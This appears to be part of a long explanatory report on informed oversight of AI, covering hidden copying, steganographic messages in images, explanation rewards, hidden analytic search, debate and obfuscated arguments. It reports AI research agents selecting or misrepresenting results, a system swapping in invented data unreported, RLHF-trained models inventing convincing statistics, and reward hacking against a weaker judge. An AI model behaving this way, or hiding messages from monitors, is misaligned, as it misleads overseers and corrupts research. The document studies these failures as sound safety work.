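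Gupta and Pruthi also tried automatic tools, including the commercial service Turnitin, and found them inadequate. This weakens one of the checks in *AgentRxiv*, which describes a system for research by AI agents. Its developers ran the abstracts of their best papers through three plagiarism detectors and found no copying, but a pass is weak evidence of originality if the detector misses most copies. Suppose that 24 per cent of such papers are copies, and that a detector flags one copy in ten and one original paper in a hundred (these two rates are invented). A paper that passes still has a 22 per cent chance of being a copy. The developers learned more by reading the papers, which they found to be mainly small variations on existing algorithms.

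If A searches a library while it writes, B can keep a list of the books A opens and compare them with the essay. There is no such list for what A's network absorbed during training.

### Christiano's toy model

Christiano also put the problem in a form that doesn't involve taste. A and B can both consult an oracle O, a black box that turns any string of 0s and 1s into another, scrambled string. The only way to find an input that produces a given output is to try one input after another. B sends A a string x, and A replies with a string y. Normally y is a good answer if O(y) begins with x. For example, if x is 0110 and O(y) is 01101001, y is a good answer.

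However, some of the answers that pass have the form

y = O(zxx),

where zxx is a hidden string z followed by two copies of x. These answers are worth nothing. They play the part of the copied essay, and z plays the part of the book.

B can put y into the oracle and see that the result begins with x, but this is true of both kinds of answer. Studying y doesn't help either, because it looks random in both cases. To show that y is worthless, B would have to find z, and if z is 100 digits long there are more than 10³⁰ possibilities. A doesn't have to search for z, because it picks z first. It then puts zxx into the oracle and tries another z if the result doesn't pass. Greater intelligence wouldn't help B, since she has no pattern to reason about. But if somebody told her z, she could confirm in one step that the answer was worthless.

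*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* proposes that developers also reward A for varying its answers as widely as possible. Bad answers would then appear only about as often as they occur among all the answers B scores highly. Christiano replied that A might produce O(zxx) with a random z each time. Bad answers may also outnumber good ones. If a plan has ten steps, with one right way to do each step and 20 ways to hide a mistake in it, there are 200 plans with a single hidden mistake for every sound one.

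### Proving an output good and proving it bad

Some outputs that B can't judge by inspection are still easy to defend. In one of Arbital's examples, A fills in part of a Sudoku puzzle, and its answer is good if the grid can be completed from there. Newspaper puzzles have only one solution, but a larger puzzle could have many. B may be better at Sudoku than A, but most of the solutions she finds to such a puzzle won't match the squares A has filled in. A can settle the matter by revealing the rest of its solution. The completed grid serves as a certificate, which B verifies by checking each row, column and box.

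In another example, A makes pictures of cats, and B has to ensure that they contain no hidden messages. A digital picture stores brightness as numbers, and nobody can see the difference between 200 and 201, so A could hide a message in the last binary digit of each number. If A first encrypted the message with the recipient's public key, only the recipient could read it, and to B the digits would look as random as those in a picture with no message.

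A can give B a short proof that such a picture is bad by revealing the message and the random numbers used to encrypt it. B then repeats the encryption and gets the same digits. But A can't give B a similar proof that a picture is good, because if A hid nothing, it has nothing to reveal that would distinguish it from a model that is keeping a message secret.

A commenter on the Arbital page drew this line between the two examples. Arbital also gives two versions of a puzzle that differ only in this way. Both use a one-way function, which is easy to calculate forwards but not backwards. In one version, y is good if it equals O(111x) for some string x, and A can prove this by revealing x. In the other, y is good if it does not equal O(111x) for any short x, so only a bad answer has an x to reveal. The original essay is like the second version, because being original means having no source.

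Some claims of absence have certificates. For example, an odd cycle proves that a graph has no two-colouring. But B can't expect such a certificate here, because good encryption is designed to prevent anyone without the key from telling whether there is a message.

B can sometimes erase any hidden message without learning whether there was one, by replacing the last digits of the picture with the results of her own coin tosses. Arbital discusses a related remedy, rewarding A for generating its output in a provably random way, but describes it as unlikely to work for very different problems. Both remedies depend on B knowing exactly how an honest A would produce those digits and being able to do it herself. To replace the parts of an essay that might be plagiarized, she would have to write the essay herself.

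### Rewarding a model for explaining itself

Most real outputs have arguments for and against them, and B has difficulty finding the arguments against. Developers can train critics to find flaws, but a critic that doesn't know the source of a copied essay can't show that it was copied any better than B can. A may be the only one that can identify the source.

Christiano therefore suggested training A to produce a report along with its output. For an essay, Taylor and colleagues imagine a list of the works it refers to or copies from. The reward would be

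B's score + λ × informativeness of the report,

where λ is a number that sets how much the report counts. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out what goes wrong when a good explanation would lower B's score. A then does best either by withholding the explanation or by choosing an output because it can be explained well, whether or not it is any good. Suppose the scores are as follows.

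| What A produces | B's score | Informativeness | Reward if λ = 1 | Reward if λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original essay, honest report | 7 | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Copied essay, source concealed | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Copied essay, source admitted | 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Writing an original essay is never A's best choice, whatever the value of λ. If λ is below 2, A earns most by copying and concealing the source. If λ is above 2, it earns most by copying and then confessing, because B learns more from a confession than from an honest report on an original essay.

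With other figures, some values of λ would work. If B gave the original essay 9.5, for example, any λ between 0.5 and about 2.3 would do. But to find that range, the developers would have to know how highly B scores the copies she fails to detect. They could estimate this by planting some copies of their own, though A's might be better disguised.

They must also decide what the report should contain. Taylor and colleagues note that a list of sources would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message or some other offence nobody has thought of.

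Saunders suggests changing what B rewards. B would score each output before reading its report, using what she had learned from every earlier report, and would reward a report only if it contained something new to her. The first time A copied from a forgotten biography and admitted it, A would earn both rewards. B would then know about the biography, so A would earn neither reward for doing the same again.

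This works only if each report teaches B about more than one case. A's rule for changing the wording might help her with the rest of the library, but the title of one book wouldn't. Saunders also concedes that A may become good at copying before it becomes good at explaining, and that B could not detect the problem in the meantime.

He has another proposal that doesn't rely on A's reports. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, B compares the essay with books she picks at random and penalizes A if she finds a source. The penalty is larger when her chance of finding one is smaller. Suppose A copied from one book in a library of a million, and B checks one book. If copying gains A 10 points, a penalty of more than 10 million points means that A loses points on average by copying. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that punishments must grow more severe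 as they become less certain.

The arithmetic is right, but Saunders has to assume that A correctly takes the penalty into account. A network that learned only from the rewards it received would probably never receive the penalty. Even if A copied all 10,000 of its training essays, each from a single book, B would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding even one source. A model that did allow for the penalty might become too cautious. Saunders thinks it could avoid writing about Shakespeare, where it might match an existing book by accident, and write about an obscure blog post instead.

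### Whether origin is only evidence

Someone who thinks an independent justification is always enough could object that an output's origin is only evidence about the output. The archivist used the model's track record in that way when she judged its answer about the letter. On this view, a complete justification for accepting the essay would mention its origin if that were relevant, so the essay would need no special treatment.

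This is right about the toy model. Whether y has the form O(zxx) is a mathematical fact about y. If A had found the same y by tossing coins, y would still be worthless, and with unlimited time B could discover this without knowing anything about A. Information about A's process would only save her the search. Originality can be similar. If the archivist wants an essay that doesn't closely resemble anything in print, she could in principle compare the essay with every published book.

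The archivist may instead want an essay that the model didn't copy. Suppose two poets independently write the same four lines, and a third person copies them from one of the poets. The three texts are identical, so neither studying the text nor comparing it with a library could distinguish the copy from the independent poems. Yet only the copier has taken credit for another person's work. The archivist is asking about the origin itself, not using it as evidence for some other feature of the text.

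The objector can still say that a complete justification would mention how the essay was written. That is true, but the archivist then couldn't judge the strength of the justification without finding out how the model wrote the essay. The same applies to the dispute over the sources of the Navier–Stokes proof. The distinction between discovery and justification still holds, because "the model did not copy this essay" is a claim about the model's process, and it needs evidence like any other claim.

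To collect that evidence, B could try to observe A's reasoning as well as its output, but Arbital notes that she would have to understand something about how A works. She wouldn't need to follow all of A's arithmetic, as long as she knew the facts its output depended on, such as the existence of the book. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano later tried to define an overseer that is better informed than any particular simpler computation. He left open whether even large teams of people could meet that standard, since some kinds of reasoning may work even though people can't understand them.

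The archivist doesn't need such an overseer for her original question about the unsigned letter. If the model had copied the novelist's name from another archive's catalogue, the name would be just as correct.

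## How a hidden search weakens a justification

The archivist had to ask how the model wrote the essay because she wanted an original one. She may also need to ask where the evidence for a factual claim came from, even though she can examine that evidence herself. If she sees only the best of many attempts, she can't judge it properly without the *search history*, the record of what somebody tried and discarded before choosing the result to report.

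Statistical tests show this most simply. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as striking as the actual data if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is 5 per cent or less, so a test of an effect that doesn't exist comes out significant about one time in 20. If someone runs 20 independent tests and none of the effects exists, the probability of at least one significant result is

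1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

The data behind that result are real and the arithmetic is right, but a reader who sees nothing else can't tell whether it came from a single test planned in advance.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, demonstrated the problem with a real experiment whose conclusion had to be false. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, the researchers reported that those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with a p-value of 0.04.

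This report was accurate, but it left a lot out. The experimenters had actually tested 34 students, some of whom heard a third song. They asked a dozen questions, including ones about the students' political orientation and the square root of 100. They also checked the results after roughly every ten students, without deciding in advance when to stop. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 33 per cent.

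Simmons and colleagues called such choices *researcher degrees of freedom*. They simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect, each starting with 20 people per group, and counted how often a researcher using these freedoms could find a significant result.

| What the researcher was free to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten people per group if the first test failed | 7.7% |
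| Adjust for gender, or look for a different effect in men and women | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop any one of them | 12.6% |
| The first two | 14.4% |
| The first three | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Most of these choices are easy to defend one at a time. In about 30 articles on reaction times, Simmons and colleagues found that the cut-off for discarding a response as "too fast" ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds. None of the cut-offs was clearly wrong, so a researcher could honestly defend whichever one gave the better result.

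### Forking paths

A hidden search can weaken a justification even when the researcher ran only one test, as Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths*. They write the test as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ stands for the analysis choices, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare. The researcher calculates one p-value as if φ had been fixed in advance, but she would have chosen a different φ if the data had been different.

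Suppose she studies equal numbers of men and women, notices which sex shows the larger difference, and tests only that one. If there is no effect in either sex, her test will be significant whenever either of the two possible tests would have been, which happens 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent of the time. Her false-positive rate is almost double the intended 5 per cent, even though she ran only one test and hid nothing.

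Gelman and Loken give the example of a 2013 study that reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. When criticized, the researchers replied that they had set out to test exactly this hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accepted this, but pointed out that a difference in pink alone would also have fitted the theory. The researchers had compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all the other days. Another team, in the same journal that year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Researchers who had just seen their own data could think either choice was the only sensible one.

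A complete and honest search history is therefore not always enough, because it records only what the researcher did with these data. The overseer also needs to know what she would have done with other data.

### Many attempts to convince a fallible checker

Arguments in ordinary language raise the same difficulty, because readers sometimes accept bad ones. Suppose the archivist thinks it equally likely that the novelist did or didn't write the letter, and asks the model to argue that she did. Suppose also that each argument has a 50 per cent chance of convincing the archivist if the claim is true, and a 5 per cent chance if it is false.

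If the model writes one argument and it convinces her, the odds become 0.5 to 0.05, or 10 to 1, which is a probability of 91 per cent. Now suppose that the model writes 60 independent arguments, tries them out on a program that judges exactly as she does, and shows her one that passed. If the claim is true, at least one of the 60 was almost certain to pass. If it is false, the probability was

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.95.

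The odds are then 1 to 0.95, a probability of about 51 per cent. The archivist could read exactly the same argument in both cases. Reading it more carefully might improve on the figures of 50 and 5, but any remaining error rate would still apply to each attempt.

A full record of the attempts would help her far more than knowing only how many there were. About 30 of the 60 arguments should pass if the claim is true, and about three if it is false. Fourteen or more passes would favour the claim, and anything close to 30 would make it practically certain. If the model had instead stopped at its first success, a pass on the third try would leave her 73 per cent confident, and a pass on the fifth only 43 per cent, less than she began with.

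These figures depend on the attempts being independent. If one misleading feature of the letter makes either all the arguments convincing or none of them, 60 attempts are no more likely to mislead her than one, and a pass leaves her at 91 per cent. Arguments from a single model are probably partly independent.

The calculation changes if the model produces a fresh answer each time instead of defending the same claim. Suppose it is solving a mathematical problem, half its answers are right, and the judge accepts 50 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones, as before. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge would accept 250 right ones and 25 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 91 per cent of the time. This holds whether it was the first answer or the sixtieth, because the earlier rejections were of other answers.

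They may, however, be a sign that the model can't solve the problem. Twenty rejections in a row would happen about once in 600 times if half the answers were right, but more than a third of the time if none were. If the problem has no solution, every accepted answer is wrong, and even a strict judge will accept one eventually. With a false-accept rate of 1 per cent, the probability of an accepted wrong answer within 500 tries is

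1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.99.

A perfectly sound checker never accepts a false result, so the number of tries doesn't matter. People could trust the Navier–Stokes theorem without knowing how many proofs OpenAI's 10,000 agents had abandoned. But a model might still search for a formal statement that is easy to prove and means less than it seems to, and the people who read it might not notice.

If a checker makes rare errors at random, a few more rounds can make up for a great many attempts. In the test with the two printed sheets, a model that can't tell them apart has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds. With a million attempts, it would have a 61 per cent chance of passing at least once. Adding another 20 rounds to each attempt would reduce that chance to less than one in a million. The archivist can't improve her judgment of ordinary arguments as easily, because she is likely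 to make the same mistakes on a second reading.

### Whether it matters that the theory came after the data

Philosophers of science have long argued over a related question, which is whether it matters if a theory predicted the data it fits or someone devised the theory to fit them.

John Worrall thinks that how much data support a theory depends on whether people used the data to fill in part of it. Suppose a theory relates two quantities by a straight line but doesn't give the slope. Someone measures two points and draws the line through them. If the relation is a straight line, the points support that slope, but they don't support the claim that it is a straight line, because a line can be drawn through any two points. A third point could miss the line, so it would test the theory.

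Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) trace the danger to overfitting. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every data point by fitting the random errors, and it will then predict new points badly. A successful prediction is evidence that the theorist avoided overfitting. But a reader who has the curve and the data can count the parameters and penalize the curve for having too many. She then learns little more from knowing whether the curve or the data came first.

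Roger White (2003) argued that a successful prediction also gives evidence about the theorist. Someone with no reliable way of choosing theories would probably have predicted wrongly, while almost anyone can fit a theory to data they already have. His argument suits the archivist, who often can't assess a theory of literary style for herself. But it depends on how many predictions the theorist made. A model that secretly wrote a forecast for each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses would be certain to get one completely right.

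In Deborah Mayo's account, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe* test, meaning one it would very probably have done worse on if it were false. The best of 60 arguments would convince the archivist 95 per cent of the time even if the novelist hadn't written the letter, so convincing her with it is not a severe test. Mayo calls this approach *error statistics*, and a 2014 blog post, *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations*, claims that the forking-paths paper belongs to it.

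The likelihood principle, on the other side, holds that the evidence that data provide about a set of hypotheses depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the data that occurred. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times and tails three times, the last toss being a tail. If the experimenter had planned 12 tosses, the p-value for the hypothesis that the coin is fair, counting only an excess of heads, is 7.3 per cent. If she had planned to stop at the third tail, it is 3.3 per cent. Yet whatever her plan was, a coin that lands heads three quarters of the time makes this sequence 4.8 times as probable as a fair coin does. It seems odd that the evidence should depend on an intention that made no difference to the tosses.

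Supporters of the principle have a good answer to the worry that an experimenter could cheat by choosing when to stop. If the coin is fair and she keeps tossing until the evidence favours a particular rival hypothesis by 20 to 1, she will succeed at most 5 per cent of the time, however long she goes on. This limit holds only if she named the rival before she started.

The likelihood principle seems right when the overseer can see all the data and knows which hypotheses are competing. If the archivist sees the results for all 60 arguments, she doesn't need to know why the model wrote 60. But if the model shows her just one that passed, she learns only that at least one of the 60 did, and the likelihood principle then also gives 51 per cent. A hidden search therefore matters whether or not one accepts the principle.

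Gelman and Loken make much the same reply to Bayesians, who combine a prior probability with the likelihood of the data. They argue that a proper Bayesian analysis must use all the data, including the comparisons that nobody highlighted. *In one of life's horrible ironies* (Gelman, 2014) compares the forking-paths paper with his earlier paper "Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons". The two are compatible because the earlier advice was to estimate all the comparisons together in one model, which pulls the most extreme estimates towards the others.

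Worrall and Mayo have the stronger argument when someone invents the hypothesis after seeing the data. Suppose the model proposes that the novelist wrote the letter at her cousin's house, with his pen and in a hurry. This accounts for every oddity in the handwriting, so the likelihood is high. To offset that, the archivist would have to decide how probable the story was before she noticed the oddities, and consider how many other writers the model could have invented an equally good story for. She probably can't do either reliably, but she could ask what the story implies about a letter that neither she nor the model has examined.

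### What AI research agents do

Coding agents are language models that can write and run programs, so they can try analyses far faster than a person. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave them data from an imaginary trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The data covered nine outcomes, each measured after 6 and 12 months, and the programme affected none of them. The researchers asked the agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them explore freely.

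Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54 per cent of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88 per cent, and GPT-6-Luna 98 per cent. Testing all 18 measurements once would produce at least one false positive about 60 per cent of the time if the tests were independent, so Luna's higher rate probably also came from choosing among subgroups and ways of setting up the analysis. The analyses themselves were sound, since Luna's chosen programs gave significant results only 4.1 to 5.9 per cent of the time when Gunsilius and colleagues ran them on new data with no effects.

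The prompt clearly encouraged selection, although it also required the agents to discuss how exploratory their finding was. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) examined all the code and model calls behind two research papers by agents and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had begun with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Two papers are too few to show how agents usually behave, but selective reporting is evidently not inevitable.

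Agents can also be selective in how they describe their results. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to look among defensible analyses for the one that best matched a hypothesis. One agent's share of significantly negative estimates rose only from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent, a change that could be due to chance, but its verdict on the hypothesis flipped. In one run it relaxed its significance threshold to use a result with a p-value of 10 per cent. An overseer who looked at the estimates would have been misled much less than one who read the conclusions.

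Some AI systems are built to select which results they report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two that carry out machine-learning projects and write them up. Machine-learning researchers set aside test data, which they should use only once, to find out how well a finished model handles new cases. Luo and colleagues gave each system five versions of a project to choose from, then swapped the test scores so that the version with the worst training results had the best test score. One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, never chose that version before the swap but chose it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. It was using the test scores to decide what to report, so those scores no longer showed how well the model would do on new cases.

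The systems also sometimes replaced the data they were given with a smaller or invented set, and didn't always say so in the paper. The AI Scientist v2 reported perfect test scores in three of its 20 runs, although deliberate errors in the supplied data should have limited it to 80 per cent in two of them and 70 per cent in the third. But Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately picked flattering measures of success. One system chose the first four of the 20 datasets on its list about 80 per cent of the time, whatever order the datasets were in, and its choice of measures also changed with their order in its instructions.

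People can search the same way when they use language models as research subjects or to label text. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether models show anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. She tried 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other details. Depending on which combinations she reported, she could have concluded that models anchor much as people do, don't anchor at all, or do the reverse. She could also have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a check on one another.

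A researcher who has a model score thousands of survey answers likewise has to choose the prompt, the model version, and what to do when the model refuses. If the first set of scores shows nothing, the researcher can produce another in minutes, and readers of the published paper won't know the first set existed. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) points out that someone working with an AI assistant leaves no record of abandoned analyses unless they deliberately keep one. Each new attempt also feels like an improvement on the last, although it is another draw from the possible results.

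### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to require complete logs. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of flaw in the automated projects, half of which contained the flaw being tested for. The model was right 51 per cent of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74 per cent of the time when it also had the logs and code. For selective reporting, with the logs, it caught 67 per cent of the cases but also flagged 27 per cent of the sound projects. If one project in ten had this flaw, only about 22 per cent of the flagged projects would contain it, and somebody would have to investigate the false alarms. A stronger model would presumably do better.

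Logs can be incomplete, for instance if someone starts a clean session after the search is over. Even a complete log leaves out the choices the agent would have made with other data. Simmons and colleagues preferred disclosure in the paper itself, such as a list of every variable and condition, because few readers will work through raw files. They expected this to deter researchers from concealing a search, since they would have to write something false rather than just omit information. There is no obvious reason this would deter an AI agent, but it does apply to the person who publishes the agent's work.

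Researchers can also preregister their analysis plan, which means publishing it before they collect data. This keeps the data from influencing the choice of analysis without reducing sensitivity, but the researchers give up the chance to learn from the data as they go. Gelman and Loken say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses in advance. They also think it almost meaningless to preregister a study of election data they already know well, and the same data may have been in a model's training set. Experiments on AI models are so cheap that a researcher can run one privately, see the result, and then register the plan. Researchers using Vaccaro's template are therefore asked to report how many prompts and models they have already tried, though this relies on their honesty.

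Researchers can explore one dataset freely, then run one fixed test on fresh data. Gelman and Loken describe a team led by Brian Nosek that found a large, significant link between perception and political attitudes. Before publishing, the team repeated the study with a new sample that should have detected an effect of that size more than 99 per cent of the time. This time the p-value was 59 per cent. Such a test requires a second study or holding back part of the data from the first, and Gelman and Loken note that nobody can collect another set of wars or financial crises. The data can also serve as a fresh test only once, because if an agent sees the result and tries again, they become part of the search.

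If nobody can get new data, researchers can demand stronger evidence to allow for the number of tests. With 20 tests, a threshold of 0.25 per cent for each keeps the chance of any false positive below 5 per cent. But a study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold would have only about a 41 per cent chance at the stricter one. Simmons and colleagues rejected this remedy because nobody can say how many tests a set of loose choices amounts to. Agents in the experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues corrected their p-values this way, but that didn't solve the problem because the agents had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

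Gunsilius and colleagues instead estimate the search from outside, by making use of the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the first attempt. They draw many small random samples from the original data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. They then restart the agent on some samples where that analysis looks at least as good as it originally did, and on others where it looks worse, and count how often the agent chooses it again. This gives a multiplier,

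λ = P(agent chooses the analysis when it looks at least that good) / P(agent chooses it at all),

and the corrected p-value is the reported one times λ. An agent that would choose the same analysis whatever the results has a λ of 1 and needs no correction. For Luna the typical λ was about 19, which turns a p-value of 1 per cent into 19 per cent. With the correction, its false-positive rate fell from 98 to 5.1 per cent.

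That took 640 restarts for each result, and the method misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance detected the effect 79 per cent of the time and the corrected test 49 per cent. The method also can't account for a person who keeps changing the prompt until the agent finds something. It requires the agent to report accurately which analysis it ran and to recognize when a restarted copy has chosen the same one, an assumption Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent". It doesn't require anyone to understand how the agent searches.

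## Training models to justify answers to a weaker judge

A model can also search for convincing arguments during training, before anyone asks it a question. In reinforcement learning it writes many arguments, and training favours the kinds that a judge scores highly. When the archivist later asks about her letter, she may get the model's first attempt, and a complete log would show no discarded attempts. But the model writes that way because earlier arguments of the same kind convinced a judge.

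If somebody merely finds a reason, such as a dated draft in a drawer, nobody has shaped it to impress her. In the earlier example, arguments convinced her of 50 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones, so a convincing argument left her 91 per cent confident that the claim was true. If training raises those figures to 90 and 60, a convincing argument should leave her only 60 per cent confident, even though the arguments now read better.

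Training doesn't have to produce this result. If the judge rarely makes mistakes, a model scores best by answering correctly. The second figure rises when it is easier for the model to give an answer that seems right than to find the correct one.

### Evaluators misled after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human evaluators. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the rewards usually come from a second model trained to imitate people's ratings. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because the evaluators also relied on simple tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

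| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. The trained story model invented statistics and quotations that evaluators found convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators couldn't follow, so they relied on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed.

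These results are weaker than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the software cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The reward model was given none of the story text. When they gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They repeated only one of the three set-ups, and did so without human evaluators. But a model that can't find the right answer can only learn to sound convincing, so the 2024 figures provide little evidence about a model with more knowledge than its judge.

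Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems and used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The trained model soon became better than its judge at solving the problems. Its accuracy rose to about 73 per cent and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward instead of doing the task. Kenton and colleagues could detect it only because they had the correct answers, which an overseer would normally lack.

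### What makes an argument convincing

Training a model to persuade people would do less harm if people were persuaded mainly by accurate claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points. The AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

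The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they were told was false.

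By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an overseer who rewards or approves an answer on the spot acts before the effect can fade. The result may not carry over to such overseers, though, because these participants were giving opinions on policy, not checking answers, and nobody was arguing the other side.

AI judges have a similar weakness. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that language models are more likely to give in to a user's objection if it comes with reasoning, even flawed reasoning. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) found that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive in its tests.

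### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second model to argue against the first. The two take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Because only one model can win, each gains by exposing flaws in the other's case.

Debate can let the judge settle a question by checking very little. Suppose one model defends a calculation with 1,048,576 steps. Its opponent picks out the half that contains an error, then half of that half, and so on until, after 20 rounds, a single step is left for the judge to check. In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power could let a fast judge settle every problem in the large class that interactive proofs cover. The judge doesn't need to know how either debater reached its view.

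Kenton and colleagues tried a short version in which the model wrote a solution, then played a critic arguing that the solution was wrong, and the judge read both. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, against 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained with the answer key. The gain from adding the critic was small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This is more useful than the gain, because an overseer without the answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

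The critic can also learn to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every time by writing at length, until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. The limit also kept the critic from making complicated points properly. They report that in a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Debate without training has had mixed results. In early experiments, short debates between people didn't make judges significantly more accurate, but later debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. The effect may also depend on whether the judge is a person or a weaker AI model, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), in which each human participant judged one debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*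 (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but success rates in all four fell as the overseen model grew stronger relative to its overseer.

### Errors that neither debater can find

The 20-round search works only if the opponent knows which half contains the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in both roles and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, though neither can say where the error is. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

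They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. She can reply only that one of the two claims is false and that she doesn't know which. Dividing the ranges further doesn't help her.

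The judge can't side with a debater just for saying there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. Checking steps at random is unlikely to show whether the argument is sound, because nearly every step in an unsound argument may be right. If an argument of 1,000 steps has one error, checking 20 steps at random would find the error 2 per cent of the time.

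A judge might discount the RSA argument because factoring is known to be hard, but Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. She assumes the claim is true, then repeats the process until she has enough false assumptions to support a wrong answer.

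A gap between how a debater reached her answer and how she defends it is not a sign of dishonesty here, so it can't be used to recognize such arguments. Honest debaters may have reached their answer by intuitive shortcuts, which they have to replace with steps the judge can follow.

### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that subclaim. The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it named the direction of the error correctly. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimate.

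Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime and divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges. The estimator replies that exactly one range contains a factor and gives each range a 10 per cent chance, which is consistent with its view that the number isn't prime. If the prover can't locate the factor, it will probably pick a range without one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. After another division into ten, the error is about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw it can't find, and the estimator doesn't have to find the flaw either.

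An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

Suppose eight of 12 studies found that a drug works. If two of those eight, chosen at random, turn out to be flawed, the majority disappears. Each of the eight had a 1 in 4 chance of being chosen, so ρ is 4. When every step in a chain is necessary, one bad step breaks the argument, so ρ is 12 for a chain of 12 steps and 1,000 for a chain of 1,000.

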